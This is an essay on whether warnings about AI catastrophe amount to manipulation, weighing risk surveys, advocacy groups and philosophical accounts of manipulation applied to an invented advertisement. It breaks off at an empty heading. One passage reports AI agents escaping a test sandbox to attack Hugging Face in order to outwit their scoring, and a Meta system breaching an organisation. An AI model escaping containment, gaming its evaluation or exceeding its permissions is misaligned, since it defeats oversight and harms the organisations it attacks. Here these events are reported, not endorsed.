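# Persuasion and manipulation in human advocacy about AI catastrophe

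## Who warns of AI catastrophe, and what they are accused of

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people who study or build AI think such an event is likely enough that the public should hear about it. They and their supporters warn of it through books, interviews, petitions, marches and hunger strikes, and critics say that some of this advocacy manipulates its audience. People who reassure the public or laugh at the warnings are advocates too, since they also try to influence the public, officials or companies on AI risk, and the same complaint can apply to them.

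### What people fear, and how likely they think it is

Much of the fear concerns AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own, for instance by writing and running code. An agent may reach its goal by means that nobody intended. If agents became far more capable than people, they might remove humans, or human control, as an obstacle to their goals. Others worry more about people using AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen. Gulf News reports in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* that many researchers see the danger in this kind of misuse.

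Advocates find it hard to say exactly how everyone would die. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI "could kill us all", conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Extinction is also a strong claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, since a process that ruined the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. A permanent loss of control would not need that mechanism, but surveys usually ask about extinction and loss of control together.

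The research project AI Impacts put such a question to AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers in an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100%.

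These figures may not be representative, because AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one in ten people replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined an earlier invitation because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the results are skewed upwards. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's method that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented because they publish less than they did, which may bias the results in the other direction or at least leave a gap.

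Researchers who think a catastrophe is possible may also worry more about other things. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Nor do the estimates translate neatly into views on policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress over the next five years and 34% preferred faster. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

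Well-known individuals differ even more than the survey averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for more than two decades, at more than 95%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, at 10–20%. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton called a one-in-ten risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about even.

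Such estimates often cover different outcomes and periods. Some people mean only extinction, while others include disempowerment, and the period can be this decade or all of the future. The word "catastrophic" is even less precise. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but "catastrophic" there meant on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

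### The advocates

The oldest institute in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, is closer to the political mainstream. It organised a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it helped draft a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

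The protest groups are newer. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to halt the most advanced AI development until safeguards exist, and it keeps its protests legal. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted civil disobedience, which it does not allow, so they founded StopAI. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, demands only that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same, according to its website as quoted by Financial Express (2026).

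Pull The Plug, a British group, fits less easily among those who warn of extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion started it around the turn of 2026, and that it wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop. PauseAI UK, which marched with Pull The Plug in February, describes that group's focus as the existing harms of AI. An "AI protest" may therefore include both people who fear human extinction and people who fear for their jobs, and the same slogan may not appeal to both.

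Company leaders and staff are the most unusual advocates, since they warn of a danger their own employers may be creating. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, backed Coxon's warning the same week. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The nonprofit Palisade Research then released filmed interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. Palisade admits that the twelve are not a representative sample, because it found them through its own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to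 talk.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's summary in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In August Meta became the third major AI company within weeks to report that one of its systems had breached a real organisation, according to WeMove Europe's petition *Stop rogue AI tech!* (2026). Coxon resigned in early September. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681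 in the week of Coxon's warning. The Guardian first reported those figures in an October article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted and Srednja.hr drew on for *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

The bigger jump followed one man's statement, not the attack itself, even though the public could learn far more from the attack about how agents behave. The figures are not proof that his statement caused the jump, because there had been weeks of bad news and PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week.

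Campaigners quickly used the incidents in their advocacy. In August, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of an OpenAI office near Seattle and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue with balloons*). In a petition, WeMove Europe told readers that the Meta breach "sounds like science fiction" but is "happening now", and within a few lines moved to the claim that without restrictions "anything could happen, fast". The breach is evidence that agents can exceed their permissions, but it is much weaker evidence for that broader claim.

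The movement is still small compared with other causes. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reported that about 20 people came to a PauseAI protest in London in May 2024. Around 300 marched there in February 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds again at a march after the July attack on Hugging Face. Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March and about 400 in July. Some individuals have done much more than march. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters when Pho (2026) asked, in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, how far the movement was prepared to go.

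### The charge of panic

The best-known version of the accusation uses the word "technopanic", meaning an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley apply it to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They object to "fear appeals", messages that use a threat to change minds, and "threat inflation", claims that exaggerate the threat. They say that these tactics aim to terrify the public and policymakers into extreme measures, and that they "crowd out reasoned deliberation". They grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics make levelheaded arguments.

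Their tests for panic are less careful than that concession. Besides quasi-religious language and allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, which are features of rhetoric, they list calls for sweeping regulation, which are part of the conclusion being argued for. Their examples of extreme rhetoric include a passage by Hendrycks which argues that competition among AI systems may select for selfish behaviour, much as evolution does among animals. That argument may be wrong, but it has premises a reader can dispute. Calling a threat inflated also requires some view of its true size, on which informed people disagree by a factor of thousands.

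Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, make a more scholarly charge. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's idea of "if and then" reasoning. A writer begins by saying that if AI gained a certain ability, humanity would face a certain danger. As the discussion goes on, readers lose sight of the "if" and start planning for the danger as though someone had forecast it. Bareis and colleagues found that the papers made many bold claims with little support and paid little attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any such future would depend.

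Their search ended in September 2024, so it missed the agent incidents of 2026, and it excluded the blogs and books in which much of this debate takes place. It therefore says little directly about campaigners. But qualifications do get lost in public debate, sometimes through no fault of advocates. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens this to "this decade", or about four years, and the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no period.

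### Four complaints

Critics often make several different complaints at once. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water", and that they tempt the leading labs because they help with recruitment. His claims that the warnings are false and that they serve an interest are separate, and either could be true without the other.

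Whether a warning is false depends on facts about AI, and a speaker can get those facts wrong in good faith while giving listeners everything they need to spot the mistake. Whether it serves an interest depends on who gains. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the employees whom Palisade interviewed, herself invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. That is a good reason to check what she says, but it does not make what she says untrue. (Whether the companies' warnings are really marketing is a further question, about sincerity.)

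The complaint of harm concerns what happens after people believe the message. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Weiss-Blatt argued in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious followers even when it contains no call to violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the psychology, the harm would not show that the warning had manipulated anyone, because a true and scrupulously argued warning could also push an unstable person towards violence.

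Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works against people's own reasoning, without coercing them or offering them reasons they can weigh, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Two campaigners might each tell a passer-by that the median AI researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first adds that only a tenth of those invited answered the survey, and that "catastrophe" covers more than extinction. The second knows both facts but withholds them, and presses for a signature before the passer-by has time to ask. Only the second campaigner's conduct raises a question of manipulation, even though both use the same figure for the same cause and a signature would likely have the same consequences.

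The technopanic charge contains all four complaints. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues allege falsehood when they write of "threat inflation", harm when they say the warnings crowd out debate, and manipulation when they claim the tactics are "meant to terrify". They also set out the incentives behind the warnings. Their evidence of manipulation is mostly a collection of alarming quotations, which show how strongly people have put the warning but not whether it bypassed anyone's judgement.

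## What manipulation is and when it is wrong

The definition of manipulation is disputed, so two people can agree about everything in a campaign film and still disagree about whether it manipulates its audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

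What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism. There may be manipulation that nobody minds. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow an example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove him. Many people would admire that. Wood also objects to definitions that make manipulation wrong by its very meaning. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", nobody could explain what is wrong with an advertisement by pointing out that it is manipulative.

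How someone defines manipulation limits what they can plausibly say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then, coercion aside, it is always wrong to influence anyone except by rational persuasion, which few people would accept.

### An advertisement to test the accounts

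Suppose a campaign group broadcasts a 30-second advertisement. A father puts his young daughter to bed as city lights go out in the window behind them. A caption gives the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey and accurately states what the figure covers and how few researchers replied. A tone that viewers cannot consciously hear plays under the scene and makes them uneasy. At the end, a voice asks, "What will you tell her you did?", and gives a number to text in support of a pause in AI development.

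The makers sincerely believe the danger is real, but they chose every element, including the caption, because they expected it to bring in texts. They never considered whether it would help viewers judge the danger.

The bedtime scene has a famous precedent in "Daisy", an advertisement that Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran against Barry Goldwater in the 1964 US presidential election. A little girl counts as she picks the petals off a flower, and then a nuclear bomb goes off. The advertisement implied that Goldwater would probably start a nuclear war. Writers on politics often cite it as manipulation, but Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Anyone who thinks the advertisement was manipulative therefore probably needs an account of manipulation that does not require deceit.

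### Bypassing reason, and why emotion is not the test

Taken literally, the natural idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning altogether excludes most of what people call manipulation. It does cover a hypothetical subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without any deliberation, which would clearly be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, however, that people almost certainly exaggerate the power of real subliminal advertising. When someone manipulates a friend by sulking until she gives in, the friend still deliberates, and the sulking is one of the things she considers.

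A weaker version holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that fits this view well. Officials who want to consolidate their power frighten the public through a compliant media, then present their bill as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety and judge the bill badly.

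But Gorin also rejects the weaker version, because he thinks that a person can manipulate with good arguments. In his counterexample, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives Jacques the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them and kills himself, and his reasoning works properly throughout. The example has little force for anyone who thinks that what James did was terrible but not manipulative.

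There is good reason to reject a definition of manipulation that covers every non-rational influence, including any appeal to emotion. Complaints that a warning about AI is "meant to terrify" sometimes seem to assume such a definition. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung in a graphic warning may learn nothing from it, since she already knew that smoking causes cancer, but the picture does not obviously manipulate her. Nor does a parent manipulate a child by asking how he would feel if someone took his toys, even though this appeal to the Golden Rule works more through feeling than through fact.

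*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) gives a reason why such appeals can be legitimate. Following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, Noggle argues that emotions make some facts stand out, as fear makes people attend to an approaching tornado. The smoker may have known the risk for years but given it too little attention. If so, a frightening picture can bring her attention closer to what the risk deserves.

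If feeling is part of good reasoning, the picture may count as rational persuasion after all. That would rescue the smoking warning, but it would not tell us which other emotional appeals are manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, reviews many kinds of influence and finds that argument and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same thing. An objection to the bedtime scene therefore needs more than the fact that it frightens parents. It needs a further premise, for instance that the fear is greater than the danger warrants.

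### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, propose that manipulation is hidden influence, which subverts another person's power to decide. In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain that an influence is hidden when people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

This covert-influence account works well for framing effects, in which the wording of a fact changes what people choose. Gorin imagines a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to refuse an expensive treatment. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides the treatment is too risky, unaware that the wording made the difference. Advocates on both sides of the AI debate have the same choice of wording, since a 10% chance of catastrophe is also a 90% chance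 of avoiding one.

The account does not fit nagging and guilt trips well. Nagging is hard to miss, and people who are being guilt-tripped often know what the other person wants, as with "What will you tell her you did?" Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, accordingly objects that manipulation is sometimes overt.

Radim Bělohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about what the manipulator intends. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while planning to ruin him. But a teenager who nags for a new phone openly wants the phone, and the advertisement ends by telling viewers what its makers want them to do.

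Even if hidden influence is only one kind of manipulation, it may be especially troubling because people cannot scrutinise an influence they do not know about. For the same reason, some writers ask whether a tactic would survive being made public.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's 1996 paper starts from the idea that a manipulator leads the victim astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to move any of these away from its ideal. (Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal in question is the manipulator's own or an objective one.)

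Iago is the model case for this trickery account. He uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to lead Othello to a false belief in his wife's infidelity, and then to unjustified jealousy. Noggle's account also covers manipulation without falsehood. In one of his examples, Jill fears that her employer will lay her off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible layoff to make her anxious, so that he can bully her into agreeing. The reminder is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

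Leaving something out can also be manipulative. Noggle's examples include charities that collect for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads. If the person who wrote the invented advertisement had deliberately left out the survey's low response rate, the caption could be called manipulative too.

Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the resulting lapse is typically or probably not in the target's interest. If advocates exaggerated people's fear of AI and this led them to prevent a real catastrophe, the fear would have been in their interest. What the advocates did might therefore not count as manipulation on Barnhill's account, but it would on Noggle's.

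The main difficulty for all of these accounts is pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Taylor, who needs a cheap room and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in to keep his place. Nobody has tricked him, and he may be right about what he would lose by refusing. Noggle's paper covers some pressure, because he thinks people who sulk are trying to make their wishes seem more important than they are. It is much less clear that Taylor's housemates distort anything in his mind.

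Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King explain manipulation in terms of pressure. In an example from their 1986 book on informed consent, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is unconvinced but intimidated, and takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden and her co-authors place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist.

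Most philosophers who write about pressure think it is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello without putting obvious pressure on him. Pressure may not always be sufficient either, since a friend who honestly admits she will be disappointed if you refuse also makes refusing harder, perhaps without manipulating you. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, therefore counted pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness in the target. Under his final definition, manipulation involves either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than either condition alone, but it does not explain what the two have in common.

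### Looking for what trickery and pressure share

Several recent accounts try to identify what all manipulation has in common. Gorin proposes that it is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jason Hanna describes it as the intentional use of non-rational means that change a person's deliberation for the worse. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The last clause covers the unnoticed tone even if supporting a pause is the right thing to do, since someone who supports it because of a noise has not done so for a good reason.

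These accounts keep the idea that manipulation works against reason without claiming that it stops people from reasoning. Their weakness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear which kinds of reasons matter. A viewer might have a moral reason, but no selfish one, to give up an evening to campaign for other people's grandchildren. Whether the advertisement leads her away from her reasons depends on which kind counts.

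Klenk looks at the manipulator instead of the target. On his indifference account, people manipulate when they do not choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. He describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. Voters who accept the arguments reason well, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them. Another example is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He means well and wants nobody to make a mistake, but he does not choose the arrangement to show pupils why they should eat salad.

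This is the only account on which the makers of the invented advertisement manipulate people even with their accurate caption, unless Gorin is right that good reasons can be manipulative. The makers used the caption to bring in texts, and a misleading one that brought in more would have served them just as well. Some people will find this account plausible. Others will think it goes too far, because a second group could broadcast an identical film out of real concern for viewers' understanding and be innocent. The account also seems to imply that a job applicant who wears a suit only because interviewers like suits is manipulating them.

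Noggle has since moved to a broader theory, which he defends in a 2025 book and summarises in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this theory, manipulating people means influencing them by getting them to make a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure causes akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone just to stop the nagging, while still thinking it is a bad idea, has made the second kind of mistake.

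The claim that pressure always works through akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) is doubtful. In one of Klenk's examples, a husband tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He is clearly manipulating her. But if she eats because she thinks a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, she has acted on her better judgement, and it is hard to say what mistake she made.

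### A concept without a sharp line

Repeated failures to define manipulation may mean that it has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that several features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, bear on whether an influence is manipulative, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, develops this idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept, which covers cases that resemble a set of clear examples to varying degrees.

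Cohen thinks the cluster is held together by the metaphor of operating another person like a mechanism. An influence fits the metaphor better if it exploits a psychological vulnerability, is not transparent, has effects the target does not welcome, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so there is no point at which manipulation begins.

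A drawback of Cohen's theory is that some disputes will have no answer. Two people can agree on every feature of the bedtime scene but weigh the features differently, and the theory gives them no rule for deciding who is right. That may be tolerable. Jongepier and Klenk quote a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though the term has no exact definition.

### Where the verdicts split

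The table applies each account to the four elements of the advertisement, given the makers' motives as described.

| Account | Accurate caption | Child and darkening city | Unnoticed tone | "What will you tell her you did?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | Yes | No |
| Covert influence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Only if the unease exceeds the danger | Only if viewers have nothing to feel guilty about |
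| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons | No for Renzo, perhaps for Gorin | Only if it worsens viewers' judgement | Yes | Only if it worsens viewers' judgement |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistakes | No | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Only if the unease exceeds the danger | If the guilt is unearned, or viewers text against their own judgement |
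| Cluster concept | Barely | Somewhat | Strongly | Somewhat |

The accounts agree most about the caption, which is acceptable on nearly all of them, and the tone, which is wrong on most. The trickery account is surprisingly lenient about the tone. If AI is as dangerous as the makers believe, and viewers were too calm about it, then the tone moved their emotions closer to what the danger warrants. A defender of the account could reply that an emotion should also rest on true beliefs, and that unease caused by a hidden noise rests on no belief at all.

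Opinions about the bedtime scene will often follow opinions about AI. On the trickery account and Noggle's later one, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may think the scene frightens viewers about as much as it should, while someone who puts it at one in ten thousand will think it tricks them. Watching the film together wouldn't settle this, because their disagreement is about the risk from AI. That disagreement doesn't matter on the pressure account, or on the covert-influence account, where the only test is whether viewers can tell what is influencing them. On the indifference account, the verdict depends on the makers' motives, and different motives could change the whole row.

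### When manipulation is wrong

Even if the advertisement is manipulative, the group was not necessarily wrong to broadcast it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the possible views using the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

On the absolute view, manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, so an interrogator who manipulates someone into revealing information that saves a city still acts wrongly. Few philosophers accept this. A more moderate view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, saving the city can justify the interrogator's manipulation, though it would still be better to get the information honestly if he could.

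On the presumptive view, manipulation is wrong unless something in the situation cancels the presumption, in which case it is not wrong at all. For example, a playwright who plays on an audience's emotions does not normally owe them an apology, and a footballer may mislead a goalkeeper about where he will shoot. Marcia Baron combines this view with another moderate one. She thinks the presumption sometimes disappears, as it seems to in drama and games, and that where it remains, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong.

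The interrogator's defence depends on the size of the harm and on his having good grounds to think that manipulation will work and that no less objectionable method would. People who expect an AI catastrophe may see themselves in his position, and may think a little manipulation is justified if everyone's life is at stake. But a group with time to publish evidence, answer critics and lobby officials will find it much harder to show that no less objectionable method would work than an interrogator facing a ticking bomb. The same conditions apply to someone who plays down the danger because he thinks that public panic would itself do great harm.

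In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects altogether the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He also thinks that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that often helps people cooperate and understand each other where argument would fail. For example, one might put a nervous guest at ease by means other than giving reasons. His conclusion depends on counting such kindness as manipulation. People who use the word more narrowly can agree with him about how to treat the guest and still presume that manipulation is wrong.

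### Why it is wrong

Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, and it plausibly makes manipulation worse, but few philosophers, if any, argue that it is the whole explanation. Manipulators often benefit by making their victims worse off, and manipulation in politics can weaken democratic institutions. However, some manipulation leaves its target better off and still seems objectionable.

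Many writers appeal instead to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own decisions. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation undermines autonomy by subverting people's power to decide, and that it therefore threatens liberal democracy. Sarah Buss disagrees. She points out that manipulators usually rely on their victims to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. She also denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation, since romantic love often involves a good deal of it and people generally don't want to give up romance.

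Defenders of autonomy can answer that a choice based on false information, or made under pressure, is less autonomous even though the person still makes it. They can add that the manipulation that lovers would welcome is not wrong in the first place. A harder case is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems to support her autonomy overall, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. Perhaps the friend undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it later. *Autonomy and online manipulation* goes further than Buss's objection and claims that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

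A third explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. This idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Mills writes that for a manipulator reasons are tools, and that "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". The makers of the invented advertisement seem to have thought about their caption this way. But Kant's view of people centers on the intellect, and if respect required us to appeal only to that, the Golden Rule and the smoking warning would be disrespectful too.

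Renzo's version avoids this problem. He argues that the manipulator takes over people's ability to respond to reasons and uses it for his own ends. This applies even when the manipulator and his target want the same thing, because he has still decided for her that she will pursue it. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, agrees that manipulation treats people as if they were machines but denies that it must show disrespect. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, combines two explanations. He thinks manipulation insults people's dignity and is also bad for their welfare, because it displaces the choices of the people directly affected.

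Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a special kind of wrong. On her "Reductive View", wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Critics of the advertisement might say that the tone infringes a right against interference with one's mind. It is harder to name a right that the closing question infringes, since nobody has a general right not to feel guilty. If it infringes none, Gibert's view implies that the question does viewers no wrong.

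Gibert's opponents can reply that some clearly wrongful manipulation infringes no right that we have independent reason to believe in. Her examples of innocent manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and *Manipulation in Work and Play* argues that the ethics of such tactics is very much in dispute. The paper adds that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, which could be true even if each wrongful case also infringes some other right.

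### Naming the troubling feature

Barnhill suggests a way to judge real cases before philosophers agree. She advises critics to isolate the "specific feature(s) of the influence that sparks the charge of manipulation" and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein takes a similar approach to the law. He proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

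The advice to name the feature that did the manipulating also guards against the temptation to assume that people who reach a conclusion we find absurd must have been manipulated. Sarah Skwire thinks that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller were too quick to see manipulation behind the purchases of people poorer than themselves. A person who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy may be just as quick to see manipulation behind a worried parent's signature on a petition, and a person who expects catastrophe may see it behind a neighbour's lack of concern. If they have to name the feature responsible, they may find that they cannot.

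They could name several in the invented advertisement. A critic might object that the tone works on viewers who have no chance to notice it. The makers would then have to defend the tone, and answering that the danger is real would not be enough. If the critic objected instead that the bedtime scene makes people more afraid than the evidence warrants, the makers would need to discuss how large the danger is.

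## Whether sincere belief rules out manipulation

Advocates accused of manipulation often reply that they believe every word they say. This reply assumes that manipulating people means trying to give them a belief or emotion that the manipulator regards as faulty. A sincere advocate regards her alarm about AI as correct, so on this view she does not manipulate people when she tries to alarm them.

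The first premise comes from the trickery account, as Claudia Mills and Noggle, in his early work, described it. They judge influence by the influencer's own standards, so Mills's manipulator must know that his reasons are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding sets similar conditions for persuasion in a democracy, ruling out appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept and to emotions she does not share. If these views are right, a woman who is terrified of AI and tries to make her neighbours equally terrified is not manipulating them, even if AI turns out to be harmless.

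Sincere belief is at best a defence against the charge of trickery. Someone who nags her brother every evening to sign a petition is putting pressure on him, however much she believes in it. Similarly, a tone hidden in a video to frighten viewers is no easier for them to notice if the person who added it was also frightened.

### Whose standard counts

Jason Hanna rejects the first premise. He thinks manipulation depends on whether the belief or emotion is objectively faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. On his view, the frightened neighbour may be manipulating people if the danger is negligible. But a fraudster who privately thinks AI is harmless, and frightens people to collect donations, would not be tricking them into a faulty fear if the danger were real. That is hard to accept, and the objective standard seems better suited to deciding whether listeners have a mistaken fear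 than whether someone has wronged them. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

Marcia Baron's objection applies whoever is right about AI. She thinks a person who aims to get others to do what she wants can manipulate them without intending to lead them astray, if she shows "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". A driver who sincerely believes he will get everyone home safely can still drive recklessly. Likewise, an advocate may be sure that her message is true and still take no care over how she gets people to accept it.

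Kate Manne goes further. She imagines Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and it seems plausible that Joan is manipulating them, although she has no conscious intention of making them feel guilty. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. If so, an advocate's honest report of her own motives would not settle much. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious aim can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, however, so the example will mostly persuade people who already doubt the premise. Baron's point is harder to escape, because an outsider can often see whether someone checked her facts without having to guess at her hidden motives. (On the indifference account, even careful fact-checking is not enough if the advocate chose her facts only for their effect.)

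### Believing the conclusion but not the argument

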